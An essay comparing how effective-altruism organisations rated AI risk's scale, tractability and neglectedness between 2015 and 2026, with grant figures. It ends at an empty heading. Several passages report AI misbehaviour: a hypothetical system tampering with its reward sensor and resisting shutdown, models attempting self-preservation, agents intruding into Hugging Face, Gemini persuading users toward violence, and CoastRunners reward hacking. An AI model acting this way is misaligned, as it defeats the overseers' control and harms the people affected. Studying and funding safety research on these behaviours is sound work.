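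Dividing AI risk makes sense if the parts need different work. A method that makes an AI reliably obey its owner would help with power-seeking AI, but it could also help an owner who wanted to seize power. The parts also differ greatly in how many people work on them. In its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and only tens on power concentration. Power concentration now has about as many people as all of AI safety had in 2017.

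The guide nevertheless ranks the two problems as nearly tied. Some 10 to 100 times fewer people work on power concentration, so under the old formula it would have to score that much lower on scale and tractability combined. 80,000 Hours has not said that it believes this. When it added the problem, it wrote that it was unsure how likely or severe power grabs would be, and that they might be less pressing than it thought. The near tie could also mean that 80,000 Hours wasn't confident enough to place either problem clearly ahead.

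The division also makes AI's rating harder to follow over time. The 2017 score has no single successor, because the power-seeking profile is narrower and Qureshi's 2026 article is broader. If alignment work becomes crowded, 80,000 Hours can recommend less crowded parts of the field, which is sensible advice for job-seekers. But AI will remain at the top of the list, so readers who look only at the ranking will not learn that the original problem has become less neglected.

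### The position in 2026

The 2026 career guide names loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics as the three most pressing problems, in that order and nearly tied. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote the chapter and published it under his own name as *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. He acknowledges there that AI risks have become less neglected, which is 80,000 Hours' plainest statement that its neglectedness rating for AI has fallen, even though AI still holds the top two places. He also asks whether some stranger problem might now be where AI safety was in 2015.

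The guide doesn't assign points, but its notes include some figures. Todd puts spending on alignment and control at $1 billion a year, an upper estimate that could be far too high. That amount would score 4 for neglectedness on the old rubric, while his figure of 1,000 people would score 6. Both are below the 2017 score of 8.

Todd also finds it plausible that 10,000 people could together lower the risk by 1%, which he equates with saving 80 million lives, or 8,000 each. Each person would then lower the risk by one in a million, compared with three in a million for an extra person in 2017. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Todd's is an average over the whole group and the 2017 figure applies to the next person to join a field of 100. With diminishing returns, the last of Todd's 10,000 people would achieve less than the average. His guess, which appears only in a note, is still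 the closest thing to a tractability estimate that 80,000 Hours has published since it stopped using points.

In the main text, Todd suggests that work on AI risk is perhaps 100 times as effective as work on the best global health programmes. EA Concepts reports that in 2016, 80,000 Hours rated AI more than a thousand times higher than health in the developing world. Not all of this difference is a fall in AI's rating. The 2016 comparison was with an entire field rather than its best programmes, and Todd also reduced his figure because very large estimates tend to shrink on closer study.

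Todd's figure is also hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' current list of problems. He thinks the best global health work has about 100 times the impact of typical work on social problems in the United States, which puts AI about 10,000 times ahead of that typical work. In the list, 80,000 Hours claims only that work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries. The two claims differ by two to four points, which a shared table of scores would have made obvious.

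80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that the list's order is wrong in at least some ways. It also writes that it would have to move its top problems down if work on them became common sense. It has not said how many people or how much money that would take.

The ranking may also become outdated for reasons unrelated to AI. Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has focused on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks) and has stopped actively investigating unrelated problems. Its views on global health and factory farming now rest mainly on past research, but those problems can change. Todd predicts in his notes that foreign aid will shrink because of cuts at the US Agency for International Development, which would make global health more neglected than it was when 80,000 Hours last studied it.

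## Open Philanthropy's ratings, 2015–2026

Unlike 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy makes grants, which show how far it has acted on its verbal ratings. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy says it has no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff often disagree, so a rating signed by one of its leaders does not commit the others.

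### The investigation of 2015

Open Philanthropy published its first assessment of AI risk in August 2015 on the website of GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) was a shallow investigation, a brief study that helps staff decide whether a subject deserves more research. It contains no ratings, but staff asked what the problem was, what a funder could do and who else was working on it, which are similar to questions about importance, tractability and neglectedness.

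*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which the funder still hosts as Coefficient Giving, gives no probability of a catastrophe. Staff thought it plausible that machines would perform many or all human cognitive tasks some time this century, and they saw two main dangers. People might use such systems as weapons or for social control, or someone might create a very powerful agent whose goals conflicted with humanity's interests. Much of the text covers their doubts about when such machines might arrive, whether they would act as agents, and how quickly they would overtake people. Staff concluded that the stakes were large enough to justify preparing anyway.

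In 2015, many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI robust and beneficial, and an accompanying document listed loss of control among many other topics. Open Philanthropy staff did not know whether the signatories meant to endorse research on that topic, but they saw a reason for concern either way. They thought an endorsement would be a reason to take the problem more seriously, and they inferred that without one, the people best placed to examine the problem were ignoring it. The second inference is a fair point about neglectedness, but it isn't evidence that the risk is large.

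There were few other funders. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, to pass on to researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute had about $1 million a year, which also paid for work on other risks. The remaining organisations were too new to have published budgets.

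Staff found it harder to say whether more money would help. A funder could pay for technical research, for studies in law, economics and policy, or for education. Musk's programme had attracted about 300 applications totalling nearly $100 million, ten times what it had to give. The applications showed that researchers wanted the money, but not that their work would reduce the risk. Staff could say only that success seemed "intuitively plausible" to them and to their main advisers, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student.

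Staff also recognized that early work might be wasted, because the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and by then people who understood the problem better might do the important research anyway. They answered that human-level machines might come much sooner and that a research field takes years to build. Wiblin gave the same two answers in 2017. Staff considered it premature to campaign for regulation.

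### Karnofsky's three judgments in 2016

A year later Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, announced that AI risk would become a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post with the same title as the investigation, he said the cause had "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability".

The importance rating depends on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of its arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, a view he called moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

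These are chances that the technology arrives, whether or not it does any harm. To get the chance of a catastrophe, one has to multiply them by the chance that the technology causes one if it arrives, which Karnofsky does not give. He wrote that misuse could do almost unlimited damage, and that a catastrophic accident did not seem very likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take. Wiblin's 1–10% for 80,000 Hours looks similar but is an estimate of the chance of catastrophe itself, over 100 years.

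Karnofsky judged AI to be more important than even Open Philanthropy's most ambitious US policy scenarios, which were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, even at a 10% chance of AI mattering within 20 years. Without the 10% forecast, he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority. Outsiders had little way to check that forecast. Karnofsky distrusted the surveys of experts because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long, undocumented conversations with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three friends who were early in their research careers.

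Karnofsky called the cause highly neglected but gave no total for money or staff. Some of the few organisations working on the risk had room for more funding, but they had little contact with mainstream AI research, where people had few incentives to take up the subject. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. Governments seemed heavily constrained. He saw some reason to doubt the rating, because several well-funded AI laboratories had expressed interest in reducing the risks and might end up doing everything that Open Philanthropy planned to support.

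Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had thought that transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and that work on such a distant technology could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because of the 20-year forecast, since present research is more likely to remain relevant if the technology comes soon. He had also learned through conversations about technical problems that people could already study. One involves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward signal. A capable enough system might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoid being switched off or repaired. This behaviour might not emerge until the system was sophisticated and had a lot of access to the real world, so the system could pass every earlier test.

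Karnofsky concluded that adding more people and institutions had "a reasonable amount of potential", and that this was enough given the importance and neglectedness of the problem. He did not say how low tractability would have to be to change the decision. He also warned that it would be easy to do harm, for instance by encouraging alarming press coverage that led to premature regulation. This possible harm also bears on tractability, because it reduces the expected benefit of extra effort.

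Few grants were ready to make, so in 2016 Open Philanthropy mainly committed senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Karnofsky and his colleagues also tested their views by asking 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics. The 25 conversations they had held by then made them slightly more positive. This was weak evidence, because most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent ones whom Karnofsky expected to be highly sceptical had declined to talk. He listed the danger of an echo chamber among his reservations.

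### Neglectedness as a funder defines it

80,000 Hours counts everyone who works directly on a problem, whoever pays them. A foundation wants to know whether anyone else would fund the grants it could make, and the answer can be quite different. If AI companies hired another 1,000 safety researchers, the count would rise steeply, but an outside group that needed to stay independent of those companies would be as short of money as before. A second foundation could also add very little to a field of only 50 people if the first already funded every good proposal.

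*Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, an annual review by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), defines neglected causes as those that get little attention from others, especially other philanthropists, relative to their importance. Under the funder's definition, its own grants don't count as attention from others, however large they become, so the rating can hardly fall because of anything Open Philanthropy does. The rating can also rise when the problem starts to look more serious, even if resources stay the same. An assessor who rates importance separately will then count the same change twice.

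The definition works least well for a donor who is thinking of joining in, because Open Philanthropy is then one of the "others", and by far the biggest.

### The grants and the slow start

By 2025, Open Philanthropy's programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reported more than 320 grants and $450 million in total, or about $1.4 million a grant. A copy of the successor page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 lists more than 480.

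In the early years, Open Philanthropy's staff were unsure what would help. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its AI governance work, saying he could not tell whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it. Open Philanthropy therefore funded academic research, new institutions and training, and supported groups that disagreed with one another about the risks and the remedies.

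Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, a rate Berger calls "too slow" in his review. A search for a senior outsider to run the work had failed, and past technical grants had been disappointing. Meanwhile, AI models had become capable enough for researchers to look for long-predicted problems in real systems, such as attempts at self-preservation, and to test countermeasures. Berger thinks he and his colleagues adjusted too slowly to the resulting improvement in the returns on technical work.

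Tractability had risen, but the funder's estimate of it had lagged behind. The published rating did not show this, and the grant totals would not have shown it either, since either an unfilled job or a low rating can keep spending low.

Berger calls the progress on AI policy in 2024 disappointing. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, discussions in the US Senate led to no meaningful law, and a well-organised lobby emerged against safety regulation. A single tractability rating for AI risk as a whole would have combined the rise in technical research with the setback in policy.

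The catch-up was fast. In the table, the technical safety figures come from Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), and the broader figures come from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Year | Technical safety research | Technical safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
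| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | no figure yet | over $1 billion expected |

In August 2026 alone the funder committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

The funder's other causes grew too, so this growth alone doesn't show that it rated AI risk more highly. Its total giving increased by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion, and AI's share rose from roughly a quarter to roughly a third. Global health has since gained relative to AI. Grants to charities that GiveWell recommends came to $87 million in 2024, about half the AI figure, but for 2026 the funder has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, about as much as it expects to spend on AI. Reid (2026) announced a further increase in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

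### The appeal to donors in October 2025

Open Philanthropy published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* on 2 October 2025, shortly before changing its name to Coefficient Giving. It called efforts to reduce AI risk "profoundly underfunded" and asked new donors to help.

The funder mainly compares AI safety with climate change. Philanthropists spent about $9–15 billion on limiting climate change in 2023, which the funder estimates is about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety. The comparison excludes spending by governments and companies and doesn't show what another dollar would achieve in either field, but it does show that donors give AI safety far less than another large risk. Whether that is too little depends on how dangerous AI is. On that question, the funder cites a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters, who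 estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would increase fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain laboratory problems. Leading models reached some of those abilities within months.

The funder also estimates that it can typically point outside donors to grant opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the least promising ones Good Ventures still makes. Good Ventures turns down some outstanding opportunities, and some conservative AI policy groups may not suit it. Policy groups also benefit from donors who fit their setting. A group working on European policy, for example, is better off with recognisably European donors. New donors can also correct the funder's mistakes. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for instance, was already funding technical research while Open Philanthropy was slow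 to expand.

Finally, many grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. A dollar from somebody else can then allow Good Ventures to add about a dollar of its own. This sounds like a doubling, but if Good Ventures has a fixed budget for AI safety, its extra dollar comes out of a marginal grant elsewhere. Suppose a dollar does v times as much good at the matched group as at the margin. The group gains two dollars and the marginal grantee loses one, so the outside donor's dollar achieves

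2v − 1

times as much as a marginal dollar. If v is 1, the match adds nothing. To reach the funder's range of two to five through matching alone, the group would have to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal grantee. The funder publishes no calculation, so donors can't tell how much of its estimate depends on matches.

The estimate compares a new donor's dollar with Good Ventures' last dollar in the same field. It could be right even if both dollars did less good than a dollar spent on malaria, so it is not a rating of AI risk.

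On tractability, the funder says there are many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past. AI progress has given safety researchers better tools, such as those for proving that software is correct, and has drawn more qualified people into the field. The funder adds that political appetite for advocacy has grown. This is hard to reconcile with Berger's report seven months earlier that appetite for AI safety policy was declining in 2024, unless the funder is comparing with an earlier period.

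It supports its case with successes from ten years of grants. Testers use Cybench, a benchmark it funded, to measure the hacking ability of new AI models before release. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, pioneered safeguards meant to hold even when a model tries to subvert them, and the UK AI Security Institute now works on them too. MATS, a training programme for researchers, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact's online courses have trained more than 4,500 people. These results show that grants can build a field and that governments and companies use its work, but none measures how much the risk has fallen.

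Coefficient Giving can call AI safety underfunded without contradicting itself, even though it is the field's dominant funder. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table of the field's donors, puts its 2025 grants at $400 million and those of Longview Philanthropy, the next on the list, at $60 million. But Coefficient Giving divides its money among several causes and tries to make the last dollar in each do about the same amount of good. It can therefore leave many worthwhile AI grants unfunded because it expects to do as much good with the money in health or animal welfare. It also can't be the independent second donor that its grantees want. Still, the phrase "profoundly underfunded" suggests that it should move some of its own money to AI safety, and it did move some.

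The funder also had an interest in making the case. Berger had named work with other donors as a top priority for 2025. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025, and it chose its new name partly to reflect them. The October appeal ends by inviting anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year to AI safety to get in touch. But the funder also recommends Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which advise donors independently of it, and admits that it is slow. Its AI grants doubled in the same year, so there is little reason to doubt that it believed the field needed money. The two-to-five estimate deserves more caution, because it is the funder's opinion of its own recommendations and few outsiders see enough proposals to check it.

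### Statements under the new name

Berger's letter of March 2026 contains the clearest upgrade of tractability. He writes that by early 2025 better AI was making experimental safety research "more tractable", and that the main obstacles had shifted from a lack of useful approaches to a lack of funding and talent. He also admits that he initially doubted whether AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He says he changed his mind because of the speed of AI progress, which he had kept expecting to slow down. Fast progress makes the problem more urgent, but it doesn't by itself show that grants can solve it.

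The letter warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026. By September the funder expected it to nearly triple, and named staff time as the main limit on its impact. It had approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It had also promised the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million for an institute, 12 days after their first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. The funder says that it still rejects many good proposals and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, another skilled person would help more than another donation, and the tractability of AI risk differs for a job-seeker and a donor.

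The funder still describes the work as neglected, but now mostly means particular parts of it. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new safety organisations, refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A field can contain such problems even when it receives a billion dollars a year from one source. Their neglect is a good reason to found an organisation, but it doesn't show that AI risk as a whole is neglected.

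The bulletin also forecasts 2026 giving by other donors: $350 million from Longview, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic. Together that is 70% of what it forecasts for Coefficient Giving, compared with less than a quarter in 2025. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan 2026) linked the next increase to AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If much of that money goes to AI safety, the neglectedness rating will have to fall even on Coefficient Giving's own definition, which is based on what other philanthropists do.

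The new money may not last. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that established donors such as Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash would shrink old and new funding together. One commenter on Chen's questions was less worried, arguing that safety funding would be much less valuable if AI stalled.

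## Founders Pledge's ratings, 2019–2026

Founders Pledge advises donors and also makes grants, but it grants far less than Coefficient Giving. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which also covers nuclear war and pandemics, had granted about $3.6 million by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Impact Report*. Founders Pledge assessed AI as one of several threats to civilisation in 2019, and by 2026 it was assessing gaps in the field that a few hundred thousand dollars could fill.

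### AI among other catastrophes

Founders Pledge's *Safeguarding the future report* (2019) summarises John Halstead's study of the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics, AI and climate change. Halstead thought the total risk of a global catastrophe this century was plausibly more than 1 in 100. He judged biotechnology and advanced AI the greatest threats, citing expert surveys and Founders Pledge's own reading of the evidence, but gave no separate probability for either.

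Halstead's 1 in 100 is a minimum for all the dangers together. It is compatible with Wiblin's 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours, which gave 1–10% for AI alone, but deriving a rating of AI's scale from it would require guessing AI's share. Halstead also called safeguarding civilisation a top priority specifically for members who value future generations, and he gave no rating for donors who give those generations little weight.

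Halstead shared Wiblin's worry that a highly capable AI system could do great damage by pursuing the goal people specified rather than what they wanted, especially if it could access infrastructure through the internet. Such a system could also make one state too powerful for others to challenge.

Halstead did not rate tractability, but listed three things donors could pay for: building a field of researchers who care about safety, technical research, and early work on governance. He thought technical research could have a large effect if advanced AI arrived sooner than expected. Such a list is enough to meet Founders Pledge's definition of tractability, but it doesn't show how much the work would reduce the risk. With help from Open Philanthropy's staff, Founders Pledge recommended five groups: an AI safety centre at Berkeley, a think tank on security and emerging technology, and three that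 worked on biosecurity or forecasting.

Halstead called the reduction of catastrophic risk "highly neglected" and gave four reasons, but did not count the money or people involved. Future generations would gain most, but they can't vote or pay anyone to protect them. The benefits are global, so no single country has reason to pay for all of them. Such catastrophes are unprecedented and fairly unlikely, so politicians and the public rarely think about them. People also react much the same to a million deaths as to 100 million. Founders Pledge's *The case for longtermism and safeguarding the future* adds that humanity spends much more each year on ice cream than on reducing existential risk.

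Some of these reasons to expect neglect apply equally to problems that attract far more money. Climate change also threatens future generations and crosses borders, yet Coefficient Giving estimates that it receives about 20 times as much philanthropy as AI safety. Low public attention to AI risk better explains the difference, since people can already see the effects of climate change. It is also the explanation most likely to weaken as AI improves.

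The political weakness of future generations can't be the whole explanation either. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones starts from the value of existing lives. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. Jones calculates that spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing the danger could be worthwhile if it lies within the next two decades. People alive today therefore have a selfish reason to spend far more than they do, provided the spending works. Spending that removed only a hundredth of that 1% risk would be worth $1,000 a person.

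### Companies and governments in the 2024 guide

Tom Barnes's *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a 140-page technical report with a condensed version, assessed AI by itself. Its six key points cover the three criteria in prose, without scoring them or giving a probability of catastrophe. Barnes wrote that general, highly capable AI would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and possibly within a few years, and that its risks would include catastrophe. He argued that companies were racing to build it without due caution, and that governments had too few resources and were too open to industry influence to protect the public, so philanthropists had to step in.

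Barnes recommended four areas: making the world more resilient to AI disasters, improving governments' capacity, coordinating the major players, and technical safety research. Founders Pledge named one organisation to fund in each.

The expected date of human-level AI had moved much closer since 2019, when Halstead could say only that most surveyed researchers expected it within 100 years. A nearer date also means that more of the people at risk are alive today. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, which announced the guide, gives Barnes's main conclusion from a secondment to the UK government, which is that governments are unprepared for dangers that AI will "very soon pose to all of us". Donors can find that persuasive even if they do not value future generations.

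The explanation for why AI risk was neglected had also changed. Barnes argued that companies would earn enormous profits from powerful AI while society bore the harm, as it does when a chemical company pollutes a river or a large bank fails. Economists call such harm a negative externality. Competition makes the problem worse, because even a well-meaning company has less to spend on safety while it is racing its rivals.

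In October 2024, Hannah Yang wrote in Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* that for every dollar that went to making AI safe in 2023, $250 went to making it more powerful. Her note explains only the figure for investment in AI, not the one for safety spending. It starts from $45 billion invested by late September 2023 and adds an assumed $15 billion for the rest of the year. It also mentions investment in generative AI alone, and does not make clear which total the ratio uses. The ratio implies safety spending of about $240 million if Yang used the full $60 billion, and less if she used generative AI alone.

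The ratio can mislead as a measure of neglectedness. If spending on more powerful AI and spending on safety both double, the ratio stays at 250 to 1, but an extra safety dollar achieves only about half as much, assuming the usual diminishing returns. If spending on more powerful AI grows faster than spending on safety, the ratio rises even as the safety field becomes more crowded.

### Bad incentives or ignorance

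Matthew Barnett, commenting on the condensed version on the EA Forum, rejected the argument from externalities. The owners of a polluting factory can live upstream, but Barnett pointed out that if AI threatens human survival, its developers are in danger too, so it is unclear why they would race if they were rational and knew the facts. He thought the main problem was ignorance. The long-term effects of widespread AI use are hard to predict, so developers may act unwisely without having any incentive to act irresponsibly. Large externalities might call for a tax on AI development, whereas ignorance would call for research into AI's likely effects. Barnes had answered another reader's question about definitions, but he did not reply to Barnett in the thread.

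One possible reply is that developers who share a risk still bear only a tiny part of it. At Jones's figure of $100,000 per person, a 1% risk of death costs a company's 5,000 employees $500 million in total and the world's eight billion people $800 trillion. A company that expected to earn several billion dollars by taking that risk would still gain, even if everyone there fully understood the danger. Barnett's argument becomes stronger as the risk rises, and rich founders may value their own lives at far more than the $10 million this figure implies. But the incentive to take too much risk disappears only if developers also give full weight to everyone else's lives.

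Competition can also push well-informed developers to race. If a rival would take the same risk anyway, a company that holds back loses the profit while its staff remain in almost as much danger. In July 2026, according to the technology site Notebookcheck, more than 1,290 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build tools for a verifiable slowdown, in case one became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) reported that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

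Few people know more about AI than these signatories, so ignorance alone is unlikely to explain why they wanted outside help. But the letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company also benefits from rules that bind its competitors. Deciding when and how much to slow down still requires the kind of prediction that Barnett thought nobody could make reliably.

Yang's account of rivalry between countries is consistent with both explanations. Two governments that would each prefer to move carefully may still race if each suspects the other of racing. In the 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union had a large stockpile of intercontinental missiles, and they led a rush to build more. A 1961 intelligence estimate showed that the Soviets had started with four, against about forty American ones. The Americans lacked information about their rival rather than about the technology,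 and better information would have reduced the pressure to race. Yang therefore recommends backchannel diplomacy, in which experts and former officials talk unofficially and can report back to their governments.

Barnett's objection affects how long we should expect AI safety to stay neglected, but not how neglected it was in 2024, which depends on the money and people it had. If companies underinvest because the harm would fall on others, they will continue to do so however much they learn, until a law or an agreement changes their incentives. If they underinvest out of ignorance, they should spend more as evidence of danger accumulates. In that case, a donor who pays for work that companies would soon have funded only makes it happen earlier, and would do better to fund research that reveals the danger.

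Barnett also criticised two passages in the full report relevant to tractability and scale. Barnes had written that people must, on the first try, both specify the right goal for a powerful AI and get the AI to adopt it. Barnett expected the first general systems to be too weak to overpower humanity, so people would have many tries and could learn from each, which would make the problem more tractable. He also doubted that an AI with its own goals would resort to hacking or manipulation by default, since trade, compromise and the legal system are usually rational ways to get what one wants.

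In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's internal testing. The incident fits Barnett's argument about many tries better than his argument about lawful means, because the agents used unlawful means but people stopped them and could study what had gone wrong.

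### A rating for resilience

Only one explicit Founders Pledge rating on all three criteria is known, and it covers a single area from Barnes's list. In *Building global resilience to AI risks* (December 2024), Yang called resilience "particularly important, tractable, and neglected". She divided protection against AI into three layers. Prevention stops anyone from deploying a dangerous system, response stops a deployed system from gaining widespread power, and resilience stops the resulting global catastrophe from becoming an existential one. Resilience could include reliable ways to shut systems down, training key officials to resist blackmail, keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and even offering a misaligned AI some resources in return for cooperation.

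Resilience can claim to be as important as prevention because the chances of failure multiply:

existential risk = chance of deployment × chance that it leads to a global catastrophe × chance that the catastrophe becomes existential

If the three chances are 50%, 40% and 50%, the existential risk is 10%. Halving any one of them cuts the risk to 5%. Prevention has the advantage of also averting global catastrophes from which humanity would recover. The gains overlap, so if better prevention has already cut the risk to 5%, halving the third chance removes only another 2.5 percentage points.

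Yang thought resilience was probably more tractable than prevention. She argued that competition will make it harder to keep dangerous systems from being released, and that prevention requires deep technical knowledge, whereas resilience can build on existing crisis management. These reasons suggest that resilience work is easier to do, but not that it would remove as much of the risk. A capable AI might adapt to an emergency plan, unlike a fire or flood. Yang gave no figures for neglectedness and relied on the observation that funders had concentrated on technical research and governance. Founders Pledge backed the rating with a $156,770 grant to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could detect and contain dangerous AI.

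### Gaps that one grant can fill

A donor could use Halstead's study to compare AI with nuclear war or climate change. The later documents compare opportunities within AI, so they are more useful to a donor who has already chosen that field. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* describes looking for gaps where the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely associated with particular actors.

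Backchannel diplomacy looks much more neglected when assessed on its own than as part of AI safety. Founders Pledge estimates that programmes involving the United States receive $1–4 million a year from philanthropists. Another $1 million would increase that by 25% to 100%, but would add less than a quarter of 1% to the $450–750 million that Coefficient Giving's comparison implies for all AI safety philanthropy in 2024. In 2025 the fund spent about $930,000 on six diplomatic projects, some mainly about nuclear weapons. Yang acknowledges that many donors stay away because they doubt they can influence relations between the United States and China, so low funding doesn't prove that they have overlooked a good opportunity.

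Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by Sammy Martin, describes five grants worth about $1.16 million, of which members gave $200,000 directly:

| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity |
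| Apart Research | $200,000 | Further manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results |

About two-thirds of the money went to FAR.AI, Apart Research and the EvalEval Coalition, to strengthen regulators' capacity to test AI models. In 2024, Barnes complained that governments were failing to act. After two years of new laws and orders, Martin complained that regulators had the authority to test advanced models but did not yet have the means to do it well.

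On this view, work is neglected when its funding falls short of what is needed, and new institutions can create needs faster than donors meet them. The EU AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and the nonprofits preparing its manipulation tests needed money before then. But governments can also fund such work themselves. If the EU would eventually have paid for the same tests, the grants allowed an earlier start rather than a lasting increase in capacity.

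Results are easier to measure for a narrow gap than for AI risk as a whole. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is good evidence that outside testing can change a company's model, but it covers one kind of behaviour. Martin's argument that manipulation is a serious risk depends on a forecast that people will rely on much more capable systems to make decisions.

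A shortage of projects ready to fund may limit this work more than a shortage of money. The fund held about $7.5 million in December 2025, more than twice what it had granted since it began, and Founders Pledge expected to spend the vast majority of it in the following quarters. It spent slightly less than $1 million of that on AI grants in the first half of 2026, though the fund also pays for nuclear and biosecurity work. Founders Pledge often has to find a team and help design the project before it can make a grant. If that is the main constraint, a further donation to the fund will achieve little until the staff find a use for it, however neglected the gaps are.

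## Giving What We Can and shorter assessments

Giving What We Can's *Beneficial artificial intelligence* gives individual donors an assessment of AI risk on all three criteria. Michael Townsend, a researcher at the organisation, wrote it in December 2021. It was still on the site in March 2026, with spending figures that stop at 2019.

On scale, Townsend argues that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and might even end it, but he gives no probability of a catastrophe. Chimpanzees' survival now depends on the choices of a more intelligent species, and people could come to depend on AI in the same way. People also struggle to specify what they want AI to do. When OpenAI trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding it for points, the system learned to hit the same target over and over without finishing the race. Like Wiblin's story of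 the cancer drug, this example makes a disaster conceivable without showing that one is likely. For the claim that the risk is existential, Townsend relies on the philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can.

Townsend also cites surveys in which most AI experts said human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive this century. But he warns that the experts had not thought much about their predictions, and that some gave inconsistent answers when researchers reworded a question.

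On neglectedness, Townsend reports that spending on AI safety research was under $2 million in 2014 and nearly $10 million in 2017, and that donors gave roughly $40 million in 2019 to reduce risks from AI. The last figure may cover more than research, so research spending may have grown less than twentyfold. He concedes that the gap between the money available and the money charities could use well was smaller for AI than for the organisation's other priority causes.

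He still calls the problem neglected because it received far less funding than other causes of comparable scale, and because he expected AI safety organisations to be able to spend more as the field grew. The first reason can count scale twice, as can Open Philanthropy's definition of neglected causes. The second could keep a field "neglected" at any size, because any growth would count as evidence that it can grow further. Even if the organisations can use the money, with the usual diminishing returns a dollar in a field twenty times larger does about a twentieth as much good.

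Townsend thought it was too early to say whether the problems were easy, or even possible, to solve, but that the stakes justified trying. The two groups he recommended, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), were both less than five years old. His assessment is more cautious than Karnofsky's "reasonable tractability" of 2016, but it isn't a low rating. Townsend did not estimate the expected result of a donation, so a donor choosing between AI and malaria still has to do that.

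### Whose judgment it is

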